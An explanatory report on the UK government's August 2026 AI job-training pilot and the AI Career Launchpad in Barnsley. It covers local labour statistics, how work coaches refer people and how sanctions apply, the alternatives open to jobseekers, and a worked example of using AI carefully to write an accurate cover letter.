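# AI training for jobseekers in Barnsley: the two government schemes of August 2026

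## What was announced in Barnsley, and by whom

On 25 August 2026 the UK government announced two schemes to train people in Barnsley, a former mining town in South Yorkshire, to use artificial intelligence (AI). Getting Job Ready with AI is a pilot that teaches jobseekers to use AI in their search for work. The AI Career Launchpad is for people who want a job that involves AI, and combines six months of training with paid, fixed-term placements with employers. Both schemes are part of Tech Town, a status the government gave Barnsley in February 2026, which makes the town a test site for AI in public services, business and skills.

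The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and the Cabinet Office made the announcement. DWP runs working-age benefits and Jobcentre Plus, the network of local offices that pay those benefits and help people find work. The Cabinet Office coordinates policy across government and had taken charge of AI only a month before.

The UK government press release *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* says the pilot will start in September 2026. It is for people who already use technology comfortably in everyday life but lack confidence with AI. Jobcentre Plus will refer them, presumably through a work coach, the adviser who meets claimants, agrees their job search with them and sends them on courses. The support "could include" help with finding vacancies, tailoring CVs and cover letters to a particular vacancy, preparing for interviews and understanding how employers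 already use digital tools. The government named no software, but these are typical uses of generative AI, programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or other content on request.

The Launchpad is a partnership with Barnsley College worth more than £400,000, and is open to local people of all ages. Its training links to a Level 4 apprenticeship, which in England is the same level as the first year of a degree. Applications were to open in autumn 2026, with the first learners starting in early 2027. The UK government said the training might lead to jobs such as helping businesses use AI tools, supporting teams with data and improving customer services. Employers who sign up get trainees on government-funded placements and a chance to try out AI in their own firms. After the programme ends, other colleges and training providers will be able to use its curriculum for free.

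### What the government has not published

The UK government gave a budget for the Launchpad but not for the pilot, and did not say how many places either scheme would have. It did not publish a syllabus for the pilot or say who would teach it or how long it would last. It also did not say how long the Launchpad's placements run or what they pay. It set no target for how many people should find work through either scheme and described no evaluation, although it wants other towns to learn from what Barnsley does.

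The one published budget, £400,000 for the Launchpad, is hard to interpret without knowing the number of places. To illustrate, if the scheme took 20 people, it would have £20,000 for each, which could cover tuition and several months' wages. If it took 100, it would have £4,000 for each, enough for a course and perhaps a few weeks' pay. It is also unclear whether the £400,000 includes wages for the placements.

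Little has been published about the schemes since August. The Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders to gain practical AI* (2026), a 3 November release mainly about other projects in the town, describes each scheme in one sentence, using the present tense for the pilot and the future tense for the Launchpad. This fits the August timetable, but it does not establish that the pilot began on time or how many people have joined it. As of early December 2026, neither scheme appears to have official figures for places or results, or a published syllabus.

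The known sum is small for a government employment programme. Andrew Western, the employment minister, presented the pilot alongside £3.5 billion of employment support for people with health conditions and disabilities, and £2.5 billion for young people. A scheme of the Launchpad's size can test a way of training people, but it cannot do much to change the employment rate in a borough of about 245,000 people.

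### Tech Town and the choice of Barnsley

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then responsible for AI, named Barnsley the UK's first Tech Town on 3 February 2026. The trade body techUK set out the plan in WiredGov's *Barnsley named UK’s first ‘Tech Town’* (2026). Residents would get free AI and digital courses through Barnsley College and the South Yorkshire Institute of Technology. Small firms would get help to adopt AI from an enlarged Seam Digital Campus, the town's centre for technology businesses. Barnsley Hospital would test AI for check-in, triage and outpatient care, while schools and the college would test it for teaching. The plan also included work on public Wi-Fi, connectivity and cybersecurity. The two August schemes build on the promise of free courses by extending AI training from general courses to training linked to getting a job.

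The technology companies Cisco, Microsoft and Adobe had each committed initiatives to the programme by February, and by August the government also listed Google as a supporter. Cisco is working with the hospital. Adobe will lead a study with the voluntary-sector body Barnsley CVS on how local charities and community groups use AI, and will base its training in the town on the findings. The government did not describe a role for any of the four companies in the pilot or the Launchpad.

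Neither techUK, in its account, nor the government, in its later releases, explained why Barnsley was chosen over other towns. The most likely explanation is that Barnsley had willing partners as well as an evident need. It already had the digital campus, a college ready to take part and a long-term council plan, Barnsley 2030, into which Tech Town could fit. Its hospital services had already moved some care into the town centre under a project called Health on the High Street. A town with these in place can start pilots within months, which a government looking for a national model would value. But this is inference, as is any suggestion that ministers chose the town for its employment figures.

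### Barnsley's labour market

Those figures do show a need, though the most detailed of them are old. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) no longer updates its local summary, *Employment, unemployment and economic inactivity in Barnsley*, which covers employment up to the end of 2023 and benefit claims up to March 2024. Barnsley Council's *Barnsley leads the way in employment support through Pathways to Work* (2025) gives a later unemployment rate. The figures below for pay, and for how benefit claims compare nationally, come from a Lancaster University factsheet, whose employment and inactivity rates for Barnsley match the ONS's for 2022.

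| Measure | Barnsley | Comparison | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, ages 16 to 64 | 69.7% | 74.2% (Yorkshire and The Humber) | 2023 | ONS |
| Economic inactivity, ages 16 to 64 | 27.1% | 21.2% (Great Britain) | 2023 | ONS |
| Unemployment | 2.8% | 4% (UK) | Published October 2025 | Barnsley Council |
| Claims for unemployment-related benefits | 3.6% | 3.8% (England) | About 2022 | Lancaster University |
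| Average weekly pay | £541.30 | £630.20 (England) | About 2022 | Lancaster University |

A town can have low unemployment and low employment at once because statisticians count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work and could start soon. Other people without a job are "economically inactive", whether they are ill, retired, studying or looking after a family. The ONS estimates that in 2023 Barnsley had about 42,300 inactive people of working age and about 3,400 unemployed people, a ratio of roughly twelve to one.

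The employment rate fell from 74.0% to 69.7% in a single year, but the ONS warns that estimates for one borough rest on few survey responses, so part of the fall may be noise. The high inactivity rate is a more reliable finding, because it was above the British rate in both years. The ONS's more recent *Local indicators for Barnsley* is consistent with it, and groups the borough with areas that have below-average employment and relatively few active businesses.

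The pilot is for jobseekers. In March 2024, 5,280 people in Barnsley were claiming unemployment-related benefits, which gives a rough idea of how many people jobcentres could refer. The real number is smaller because the pilot excludes people who are not at ease with technology. Most of the borough's inactive residents are not looking for work, and for many of them the obstacle is a long-term health condition, which help with cover letters would not remove.

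Barnsley has other programmes for that larger group. The Pathways to Work Commission began in July 2023 to work out how every resident of working age could find a route into employment. IFF Research's *Survey of Economically Inactive Residents in Barnsley and South Yorkshire* (2024) gathered evidence for it. Barnsley Council's *Corporate Performance Report Year-End 2025/26* records only 161 jobs secured through the "EI Trailblazer", apparently the economic inactivity programme, against a target of 400.

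Pay in Barnsley is also low. Average weekly earnings were about 14% below those in England, so a scheme that moved people into better-paid technical work could matter even in a town with few unemployed people. The Launchpad is meant to lead to jobs of that kind, but many residents are qualified well below Level 4. In Barnsley Council's *Ward profiles*, which are undated and probably some years old, 30.5% of people in Central ward have no educational qualifications, which the council describes as 8% above the national average. The figure may be lower for the borough as a whole.

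### The hospital pilot and the Upskilling Challenge Fund

DSIT announced two earlier pieces of Tech Town work on 25 March 2026, in the UK government's *Faster care for patients, less admin for NHS staff*. Cisco was to begin work in April on a "Healthcare Living Lab" at Barnsley Hospital, where staff would try out ready-made AI tools. The priorities were outpatient care and managing waiting lists, and the hope was to reduce missed appointments and paperwork. Cisco also planned to offer hospital staff free courses in digital skills, including the basics of AI.

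The second was the AI Upskilling Challenge Fund, worth £800,000, for organisations with ideas for training people and businesses that ordinary courses tend to miss. The UK government expected to choose the recipients by the summer. The Cabinet Office announced them on 3 November:

- Barnsley College will take mobile training units to hospital and social care staff and to the wider community, for short taster sessions.
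- Atheni will train 140 people, most of them aged 40 or over, at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms. They will use AI for quotes, tenders and safety paperwork, with each firm's own documents as material.
- Fossu, the company behind the training business Ignite AI, will run programmes for 100 residents, chiefly women returning to work and young people, who will use AI on problems that local businesses and community groups face. Its partners are Barnsley YMCA, Postnatal Minds and the local chamber of commerce.
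- Optimise Cyber Solutions, with Abbeydale Training, will help twenty small businesses adopt AI safely.

In March the government hoped to support "hundreds of businesses" as well as the local community. The November project descriptions specify a total of 26 places for businesses and 240 for individuals, but give no figure for the college's sessions. The projects could still reach more people, since taster sessions can take in many at low cost, but an hour in a mobile unit offers much less help than a course built around a firm's own tenders.

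Most of this money goes to people who already have jobs or run businesses. Fossu's project is the most similar to the August schemes, because it includes people returning to work. The company was already active in the town. Ignite AI advertised a ten-week evening course for small business owners, funded by DSIT under the Tech Town programme, with a new group starting on 15 September 2026. An unemployed resident could therefore come across several AI courses in Barnsley at once, with different organisers and aims.

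### Who is responsible now

DSIT, which funded that course, no longer existed when the course began. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had broken up the department in July 2026 and shared out its work. According to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, first published on 22 July, the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. A new AI Taskforce went into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which was also new. Policy on local economic growth, the other half of Tech Town's purpose, moved to a unit called No. 10 North.

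Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has spoken for Tech Town in both the August and the November announcements. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop, writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, objects that the minister's responsibilities are now split between two departments, neither of which houses the Government Digital Service, the team that builds the state's online services. Dunlop expects that dispersing DSIT's work will make coordination harder, and calls the change a mistake.

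Tech Town is exposed to that risk because it joins up training, hospitals, business support and digital infrastructure, which are now the responsibility of several departments. The awards from the Upskilling Challenge Fund arrived later than planned, but nothing published connects the delay to the reorganisation. The two job schemes are better protected because each has an organisation with a clear role. The DWP's jobcentres refer people to the pilot, and Barnsley College is the partner for the Launchpad.

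Control of Barnsley Council also changed at the local elections of 7 May 2026, when Labour lost power for the first time since the council's creation in 1974 (Soanes, *Labour lose control of Barnsley for first time since 1974*, 2026). Reform UK won 42 of the 63 seats, Labour 11, the Liberal Democrats 8 and independents 2 (Barnsley Council, *Barnsley’s local elections results 2026 announced*, 2026). Five days after the vote, the Reform UK group chose William Brown as its leader (Barnsley Council, *Reform UK group in Barnsley chooses a Leader and Deputy Leader*, 2026), and he now leads the council.

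The new administration has continued the council's support for Tech Town. Sir Stephen Houghton, the previous leader, welcomed the hospital pilot and the fund in March. In November Luke Wheat, the cabinet spokesperson for regeneration, welcomed the four awards and repeated the ambition to make Barnsley the UK's leading digital town.

Money may be a bigger problem than party politics. The London Economic's *Reform council set to raise taxes* (2026) reported that in November Brown dropped a campaign promise to freeze council tax, citing a budget gap and the rising cost of social care, which takes 70% of the council's spending. The government did not mention any council money in either job scheme, so the shortfall does not threaten them directly, but it makes the council unlikely to be able to pay to continue them if national funding stopped.

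## Who can join, and what else is open to jobseekers

Jobcentre Plus controls entry to Getting Job Ready with AI, so a jobseeker in Barnsley has to ask a work coach for a place. The coach looks for people who are comfortable with everyday technology and want more confidence with AI. The UK government gave no age limit and did not say whether participants must be claiming a benefit, although most people who see a work coach are.

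People apply to the AI Career Launchpad themselves, and applications were due to open in the autumn. The government did not say where to send them, but Barnsley College is the obvious place to ask. It also did not say in August who counts as local, whether people already in work can join, or what qualifications the course requires. The course is for all ages, but it may assume some earlier study, as training linked to Level 4 usually does.

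Applicants who receive Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, should speak to their work coach before accepting a place, because the government has not explained how six months of training would fit with the time they have agreed to spend looking for work.

### What a work coach has to judge

A work coach first needs to know whether a person is struggling with the job search itself, rather than with bus times or childcare costs. If so, the coach applies the pilot's two conditions, which are that the person has enough digital skill to follow the course and still has enough to learn about AI to benefit from it.

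One likely mistake is sending someone to AI training when they first need a course in basic computer skills. Some people do everything on a phone and would call themselves comfortable with technology, because they bank, shop and send messages without trouble, but they have never saved a document in a folder or attached a CV to an email. In a session on tailoring CVs, they could spend the hour looking for the file and might conclude that AI is too hard for them.

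The opposite mistake is to send someone who already uses AI well. This does less harm to the person, who loses some time, but it takes a place from somebody else. It could also make the pilot look more effective than it is, because a skilled applicant might have found work anyway. But coaches should not confuse frequent use with skilled use. A claimant who sends forty AI-written letters a week without reading them may be exactly the kind of person the pilot is for.

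A coach could check for both mistakes in a few minutes. To test basic computer skills, the coach could ask the claimant to find their CV and email it. To see whether the claimant checks what AI produces, the coach could ask for a letter they wrote with it and what they changed. These tests are only examples, since DWP has not published how its coaches choose people for the pilot.

DWP's designers have a way of sorting jobseekers that could help with part of the decision. In *How user-centred design shaped a new jobs and careers homepage* (2026), they describe mapping people's confidence about finding work against the effort they put into it, which produced four groups:

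- "Resilient and ready" people apply actively and expect to find work soon.
- "Hopeful but passive" people expect a job to turn up but rarely apply.
- "Discouraged but trying" people keep applying without much confidence, perhaps by methods that do not work.
- "Stuck and overwhelmed" people find the search confusing and avoid applying.

The pilot looks most useful for people who are discouraged but trying, because they already put in the effort and could gain from a better method. For someone who is stuck and overwhelmed, a new tool may only add to the confusion. But the four groups are based on attitudes to work, and a person in any of them may be good or bad with computers, so a coach would need to know both a person's group and their computer skills.

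Work coaches receive some training that touches on AI. In a written answer on 1 September (UK Parliament, *Unemployment*, 2026), the employment minister, Andrew Western, said that DWP regularly updates its programme for work coaches to reflect changes in the labour market, including the growing use of AI. The programme aims to help coaches hold informed conversations about new kinds of job and changing demand for skills. This is useful background, but coaches need a different skill to judge how well a claimant uses a chatbot.

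### Whether a claimant can refuse a place

The government has not said whether attending the pilot is voluntary, or whether turning down a place could affect someone's benefits. Under the general rules of Universal Credit, both depend on whether the work coach has recommended the course or required it.

Claimants accept a "claimant commitment", a record of what they will do in return for the benefit. Under the Welfare Reform Act 2012, a work coach can require many claimants to prepare for work, including through training. A claimant who fails to meet a requirement without good reason, such as illness, can receive a sanction, a temporary cut in benefit. An adult who has to look for work and misses a required course normally loses the standard allowance, the basic part of Universal Credit, until they comply and then for seven more days. The extra period rises to 14 days for a second failure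 within a year and 28 for a third. A claimant can ask DWP to reconsider the decision and then appeal to a tribunal.

Declining a course that a coach has only suggested is not a failure of this kind. The government's press release does not limit a coach's legal powers, even though it describes the pilot as for people who "want more confidence", which sounds voluntary. It is safest for claimants to ask whether the referral is a requirement and get the answer in writing in their online Universal Credit journal.

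Under an earlier campaign, Way to Work, DWP tested software in 20 jobcentres to match claimants to vacancies and said it would not sanction anyone who refused to use it, according to Robotics and Innovation's *UK’s Jobcentre Plus to trial AI-powered employment matchmaker*. DWP could easily make the same promise for the Barnsley pilot. That would reduce the harm from a mistaken referral, because a person who could not follow the course could leave without fear of losing money.

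### How the alternatives compare

Jobseekers who cannot get or do not want a place on the pilot have other sources of help. The table compares these sources with the pilot.

| Option | What it offers | Who can use it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting Job Ready with AI | Hands-on help with using AI to find and prepare for work | Barnsley jobseekers referred by Jobcentre Plus | A published syllabus, length and number of places |
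| AI work assistant | Help at any hour with job ideas, CVs, applications and interviews | People aged 16 and over | A person to check its answers, and any advice on benefits |
| Gen AI for Jobseekers | A free online course with exercises and a certificate | Young people, especially those out of work and education | A tutor who knows the learner |
| Liverpool tools | Better information for the advisers who help young people | People aged 16 to 24 in Liverpool City Region | Anything to use yet, and any role in Barnsley |
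| Work coach appointment | Advice from a person who knows the claimant's situation and can refer them elsewhere | Mainly benefit claimants | Time for teaching |

### The AI work assistant

The assistant is the closest substitute for the pilot, because it helps with nearly all the same tasks. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced it on 8 June 2026. *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026* (Starmer, 2026) describes it as a tool to help people who are out of work find suitable jobs and create CVs. The Star's *Starmer to roll out UK job centre tools to beat AI work* (2026) reports that DWP was to try it for three months as a "job centre in your pocket".

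The assistant is part of Work Hub, DWP's website for jobs and careers. It runs on Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic. People can sign in with GOV.UK One Login, the government's shared account system. Using the site is optional, according to DWP's *Work Hub privacy policy*.

DWP's *Work Hub terms of use*, last updated in May 2026, warns that AI answers may be false, incomplete or misleading, and that nobody checks them before the user reads them. Work Hub gives no advice about benefits. A claimant could ask the assistant to improve an application for a part-time job, but would have to ask a work coach how the wages would affect their Universal Credit.

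The assistant helps people produce a CV straight away, while the pilot, if it works as the government describes, should teach them to use AI with more confidence, whichever program they choose. The two could work well together, because people who can already tell a good letter from a bad one will get more out of the assistant.

DWP does not appear to have published any results from the trial. If the three months ran from the announcement, the trial would have ended in early September. The Work Hub homepage, *Get work that works for you*, was still labelled "experimental" on 3 August. The assistant has probably continued beyond its trial, since an official page offering help with CVs, applications and interviews, *Get help applying for jobs*, was still online in late November. This is not certain, because the page does not mention the assistant by name.

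There is little evidence on quality. DWP's designers found that people moved easily through a homepage built around statements such as "I've applied for so many jobs and I'm not getting anywhere", which did much better than one built around a list of products. This is a good sign for the website, but it does not show whether the assistant's advice is sound. The Career Development Institute (CDI), the professional body for careers advisers, was less positive. Its *DWP launches new Find a Job service for joined-up experience* pointed readers to a video review by Chris Webb, which found problems with the assistant and DWP's new vacancy search, but did not list them.

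DWP says that it keeps anonymised records of chats and account activity for up to 24 months and does not use them for benefit claims. In *Building a Modern Employment Service* (2026), it says that the wider service, which is still in development, will let it see what Universal Credit claimants have done to find work and how they are meeting the commitments agreed with their work coach. This does not contradict the policy on chat records, which covers an existing tool, but claimants who rely on that policy should check it again as the service grows.

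### Gen AI for Jobseekers

Movement to Work, a charity that helps young people into jobs, offers a free online course on the same subject as the pilot. A 19-year-old in Barnsley could start it without waiting for a referral. Learners work at their own pace through short videos and exercises on exploring careers, tailoring applications, practising interviews and planning their next steps. They have an AI tool to practise with and receive a digital certificate at the end. The charity says in *Levelling the Playing Field* that it developed the course with Microsoft and the consultancy Accenture, and that jobcentres and Youth Hubs across the country are beginning to use it.

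The course grew out of research that the charity launched in September 2024 on young people who were not in education, employment or training. Most of them had heard of generative AI, but very few used it to look for work. A lack of knowledge and confidence, and doubt about what counted as responsible use, stopped them, not a lack of interest. This supports the idea behind the Barnsley pilot, which also aims to build confidence. But the research covered only young people and had Microsoft and Accenture as partners, and AI use has spread quickly since. A coach in late 2026 will probably meet more claimants who already use AI than the research suggests.

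Movement to Work also ran sessions in person at jobcentres and Youth Hubs, and says it has trained more than 4,000 people. That total includes youth workers and coaches as well as young people, and does not show how many of them found jobs.

The main weakness of an online course is that learners have to motivate themselves, which may be hard for someone who already avoids applying for jobs. A classroom gives people a fixed time to turn up and someone to ask when they are stuck. This is the best reason to prefer the pilot, if it is taught in a classroom. The government promised "hands-on support" but did not describe the setting.

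### The Liverpool tools

The plans for Liverpool offer jobseekers nothing yet. On 20 November 2026 the government agreed a 12-month partnership between Liverpool City Region and the Incubator for AI, its team of AI engineers. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026), the engineers will start work in January 2027 inside the region's combined authority and its six councils. They will focus first on people aged 16 to 24 who are out of work and education or at risk of it.

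The Barnsley pilot teaches jobseekers to use AI, whereas much of the AI in Liverpool will be for their advisers. The Liverpool partners want to combine information from different public services so that advisers can spot sooner when a young person needs help. Trained professionals will still decide what support each person gets, and the partners have to agree how to share data and protect privacy before they use any personal information.

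This approach could reach people the pilot will miss. A young person who never visits a jobcentre cannot get a referral from one, but might appear in school or council records. The drawback is that public bodies would combine information about people who have not asked for help. The government hopes to work with England's other mayoral authorities in the same way. South Yorkshire has a mayor, so similar tools could come to Barnsley, but nobody has announced any.

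### Work coaches, careers advisers and the changing jobcentre

Most claimants still start with an ordinary work coach appointment. A coach can discuss health, childcare and benefits as well as applications, and can refer people to the pilot or to other programmes, such as the Sector-based Work Academy Programme, which combines training for a particular industry with work experience. Coaches tend to be short of time. In *Building a Modern Employment Service*, DWP says it wants computers to take over routine work so that coaches can concentrate on conversations, and it asks coaches what would free more of their time.

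Jobcentres also now offer careers advice, and adults can see an adviser there or speak to one by phone. The government is merging Jobcentre Plus with the National Careers Service in England into a single Jobs and Careers Service, meant for everyone and not only people on benefits. On 1 October 2026, about 500 qualified careers advisers and 300 support staff moved into DWP from the contractors that used to run careers advice (Mellor, *Hundreds of outsourced careers staff move in-house to DWP*, 2026).

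DWP plans to serve about 300,000 people a year with about 800 staff. The contractors served about the same number with an estimated 1,000. Each qualified adviser would see about 600 people a year, or roughly a dozen a week. An adviser would have time for a proper conversation with each person, but not to teach them a course in using AI.

The rest of the reform has no fixed timetable. In an answer on 26 October, recorded in UK Parliament's *Jobcentres* (2026), the minister, Western, said that the government hopes to complete as much as possible by the end of this Parliament and has not yet approved a budget. Under the merger, an adult in Barnsley who claims no benefits can now go to a jobcentre for careers advice, but the government has not said whether a careers adviser can refer that person to the Getting Job Ready with AI pilot.

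The merger should at least make it easier to see someone in person, which matters most to people who have been out of work for a long time. Lizzie Crowley, skills adviser at the CIPD, the professional body for human resources, welcomed the government's use of technology to support jobseekers but said face-to-face support "remains essential" for those furthest from work.

People who only want written advice can read *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your Job Search*, a free guide on DWP's JobHelp website. It includes a warning not to rely on AI alone. Every adult in the UK can also take the government's free AI Skills Boost courses, which cover AI skills for work in general.

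### Three invented jobseekers

These three people are invented, but their situations are ordinary ones. All of them live in Barnsley and claim Universal Credit.

Karl is 54 and drove a forklift until the warehouse closed. He uses his phone for messages and football scores, and his daughter set up his email. When asked, he says he is comfortable with technology, but when his work coach asks him to email his CV, he has only a paper copy. The pilot and the AI assistant would both be a mistake for now, because Karl could not easily correct what the assistant wrote. He should stay with his work coach and take a basic digital course, perhaps one of the free ones promised under Tech Town. A work academy in warehousing or logistics could suit him even better, since an employer would see him work before reading anything he had written. The pilot might make sense in a few months, if he still needed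 it.

Denise, who is 41, worked in a school office for ten years and is good with spreadsheets. She has sent the same CV to thirty employers and had one interview. She tried a chatbot once, but it invented a qualification for her and she never went back. Denise is the sort of person the pilot is for, because she can follow the lessons, is already making an effort, and needs to learn how to direct the software and catch its errors. The AI assistant could help in the meantime, but it might invent something too, and on her own she might give up again. If the pilot has no places, she could try the Gen AI for Jobseekers course. Its examples are for younger people, but the tasks are the same.

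Aidan is 22, has a college qualification in computing and uses AI every day. He writes a new letter for each vacancy, checks it against the advert and gets regular interviews. He wants to work with data, but employers keep choosing people with experience. Neither the pilot nor an online course on job applications would teach him much. The Launchpad suits him best, because its paid placements could give him the experience he lacks. He should ask Barnsley College now about applying and keep looking for work, since the first learners do not start until early 2027 and he may not get a place.

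Aidan may also qualify for a guaranteed job. DWP's *90,000 young people furthest from work to be given guaranteed job* (2026) promises a fully funded six-month job, from the end of November, to every eligible person aged 18 to 24 who is on Universal Credit and looking for work. Young people normally qualify only after claiming for 12 months, according to EconoTimes' *UK Government Offers Day-One Jobs Guarantee Access to Care Leavers* (2026). If Aidan has been claiming for that long, he could be earning before the Launchpad begins, though the job might have nothing to do with data.

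## Using AI to find vacancies and write applications

The steps below cover two of the tasks the UK government named: finding suitable roles, and tailoring CVs and cover letters. The syllabus for Getting Job Ready with AI is unpublished, so the steps draw on guidance from employers, universities and DWP, and the pilot's teachers may take a different approach.

Each step uses the same invented example, a jobseeker called Paula. She is 38, lives in Barnsley and worked for six years in a warehouse that supplied bathroom fittings, until the firm moved away. She wants an office job in stock control.

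### Listing experience and finding vacancies

Paula's first step is to write down what she has done, before opening any AI program. Civil Service Careers' *A candidate’s guide to artificial intelligence (AI) in recruitment* recommends listing examples first, then asking AI to help structure them, perhaps in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result). Without these facts about Paula, the program can only describe what warehouse workers usually do.

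Paula's list is short. She counted about 200 product lines a week with a handheld scanner, booked deliveries in on the computer and checked each one against the purchase order. Most days she rang carriers about late or short loads. She nearly leaves out a stock problem she solved, because it does not feel like an achievement. The system showed forty mixer taps that nobody could find, and she worked out that colleagues were putting them in the bay for an almost identical model. Her supervisor changed the labels.

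Next Paula looks for roles. On her own she would search for "warehouse operative", the only job title she has held. DWP's guide for its own job applicants, on the Civil Service Careers website, suggests telling an AI tool your skills, experience and ambitions and asking which roles might fit. Paula does this and gets "stock control administrator", "goods-in clerk" and "transport clerk", which she types into an ordinary job site. Many job sites also have their own AI, as JobHelp explains. It can narrow vacancies by type of work, location and salary, and on some sites it can match a whole CV against them.

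A chatbot may recommend a job that closed last month or quote a wage from another part of the country, so Paula checks each vacancy on the employer's website before spending time on it. She chooses a stock control job at a wholesaler (also invented) a short bus ride away.

### Employers' rules on AI

Before writing anything, she checks whether the employer allows AI. Employers' rules vary widely. Knutsford Town Council, in Cheshire, prohibited applicants from using AI to write applications due in March 2026 and said it would not consider any in which it detected AI. In Kirklees, which borders Barnsley, the council's *AI Guidance for our Applicants* lets applicants use AI for help with spelling, grammar, structure and ideas, and does not require them to declare it.

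The Civil Service takes a position between these two. Applicants may use AI to refine their ideas, research the organisation and check their writing. They may not use it to invent or inflate experience, to produce generic answers and copy them in, or to complete personality and ability tests. They must confirm that what they submit is true, and recruiters may reject an application that uses AI inappropriately. The Scottish Government's *Recruitment* guide for candidates is firmer, and says the government will withdraw an application from anyone who presents AI-generated experiences as their own.

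The advice to health service employers is softer. NHS Employers' *Guidance on the use of artificial intelligence in candidate applications* (2025) recommends against automatically rejecting people who have used AI or seem to have. It suggests talking to a promising candidate to check that they understand what they wrote. It also says employers could ask applicants to declare which tools they used and why, but leaves the policy to each organisation, so it is worth checking Barnsley Hospital's application form for a question about AI.

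Barnsley Council's *Help with council job applications* gives detailed advice but includes no rule on AI, so an applicant who wants to be sure whether they can use it would have to ask the council.

These differences matter for the pilot because "tailor CVs and cover letters" could mean having AI write a letter or having it improve one. JobHelp describes the second, more cautious use, where AI edits a covering letter or picks up points the applicant has missed. A participant who learns only to generate whole letters will be using a method some employers forbid. Paula can ask AI for a draft because her wholesaler allows AI help as long as the content is true, but she would have to write the application herself for an employer like Knutsford.

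### Matching the requirements to evidence

The wholesaler lists six requirements. The University of Manchester's *Using AI CV prompts* includes a request that sets each of an employer's requirements beside the evidence in a CV, points out gaps and tells the program not to invent experience. Paula uses a shorter version:

> Here are six requirements from a job advert and a list of things I have done at work. Make a table showing which items on my list are evidence for each requirement. If the evidence is weak or missing, say so. Do not guess or add anything.

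After she has corrected it, the table looks like this:

| Requirement | What Paula has done | Enough evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and recording stock | Counted about 200 product lines a week with a scanner | Yes |
| Accurate data entry | Booked in deliveries and checked them against orders | Yes |
| Finding out why stock figures are wrong | Traced the missing taps to the wrong bay | Yes |
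| Dealing with carriers by phone | Rang them most days about late or short loads | Yes |
| Excel, including formulas | Typed into spreadsheets that other people had built | No |
| Raising purchase orders | Used them to check deliveries, but never raised one | No |

Whether meeting four of the six requirements is enough depends on the employer. Barnsley Council marks each requirement as essential or desirable, and shortlists only people who prove, with examples, that they meet all the essential ones. If it has a lot of applicants, it also considers the desirable ones. If this were a council job with Excel formulas marked essential, Paula probably wouldn't be shortlisted. The wholesaler has not said which requirements it would relax, so she decides to apply.

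### A faulty draft and its correction

Paula gives the program the advert and her list, and types: "Write a strong cover letter showing that I meet all six requirements." It produces this:

> I would like to apply for the Stock Control Administrator position at [Company Name]. I have six years of experience in logistics and have reduced stock discrepancies by 35%. I regularly raised purchase orders with key suppliers, and I am highly proficient in Excel, including pivot tables and advanced formulas. I work well in fast-paced environments.

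Her request caused much of the trouble, because she asked the program for proof of six things when she had evidence of only four. It could do as she asked only by making up the other two.

Paula checks each claim in the draft against her own list. The six years are on it, but the 35% is not, and nobody at the warehouse measured it. The Excel skills and the purchase orders are false. The draft also leaves out the taps, which are her best evidence. *AI in the World of Work*, a checklist for students from BCS, the professional body for computing, offers another test, which is whether the applicant is ready to explain or expand on any answer. Paula could not do this for pivot tables.

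She tries again with a narrower request:

> Using only the facts in my list, draft a cover letter of under 200 words. Give an example for each of the first four requirements. Say that I have not built Excel formulas or raised purchase orders. Do not add figures, software or duties. Use plain words and British spelling.

The new draft is accurate but stiff, so she reads it aloud and changes whatever she would not say to a person. This is what she sends:

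> I'd like to apply for the stock control job. I worked for six years in a bathroom warehouse, where I counted about 200 product lines a week with a scanner. I also booked deliveries in on the computer, checked them against purchase orders every day, and rang carriers most days about late or short loads. I like finding out why the numbers are wrong. Our system once showed forty mixer taps that nobody could find. I worked out that they were going into the bay for a nearly identical tap, and my supervisor changed the labels. I have typed into Excel sheets but haven't built formulas or raised purchase orders, and I'd be glad to learn both.

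Some advisers would leave out the last paragraph, which would also be honest if nothing else in the letter implied that she had those skills. Paula keeps it because the employer asked about both skills and would find out in her first week that she lacked them. She tailors her CV in the same way, moving counting and data entry above lifting and packing, and adds nothing that is not on her list.

The letter may still fail, since another applicant could have all six skills. But Paula can defend every sentence of it in an interview.

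### How mistakes come to light

Paula has to keep personal details such as her home address out of the AI tool from the start, because the finished application won't show whether she shared them. BCS advises leaving out names, addresses, contact details and identity documents, and the University of Sheffield's *Using AI for applications* tells students to remove personal details before pasting in a CV. Paula can add hers after the AI has finished. Civil Service Careers also warns applicants not to enter sensitive information about the organisation they work for. This would rule out a list of the warehouse's customers and their prices, but not the tap story.

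Invented facts in an application tend to come out late, when they do the most damage. Barnsley Council may test whether a candidate can use Excel, and it asks people to bring their certificates to an interview. An applicant who falsely claimed to know how to use pivot tables would lose the job after spending a day preparing for it. DWP holds users responsible for the accuracy of the personal information in their CVs, even those made with the AI work assistant.

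Generic wording is obvious straight away. *SHOULD I USE AI TO WRITE MY CV?*, a guide for students, lists American spellings, unfilled placeholders and leftover offers from the chatbot to do more as signs of AI use. Paula's first draft had two of the three. NHS Employers adds stilted language, a tone that changes partway through, and answers that miss the criteria. Several applicants giving much the same answer is another strong clue.

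None of this proves that somebody used AI. JobHelp says recruiters can spot it "with little difficulty", but NHS Employers says no reliable technology exists to detect it and advises against using unproven tools. NHS Employers' caution is better founded. A recruiter who spots clumsy AI letters can't know how many well-edited ones they missed, and some of the supposed signs, such as too many semicolons, also appear in letters people write themselves. Recruiters could wrongly suspect someone who writes formally or in a second language.

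Employers can spot mass applications when a letter names the wrong firm or dwells on forklift driving for a desk job, or when they ring an applicant who cannot remember applying. NHS Employers suggests that organisations with too many AI-generated applications use forms with a section for each requirement, and hold short telephone interviews before the main ones. Both measures make many quick applications less useful than a few careful ones.

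### Why a careful letter used to count

Paula spent an evening on her letter. Someone else could now use AI to write a passable one in a minute, which affects what an employer can learn from either letter.

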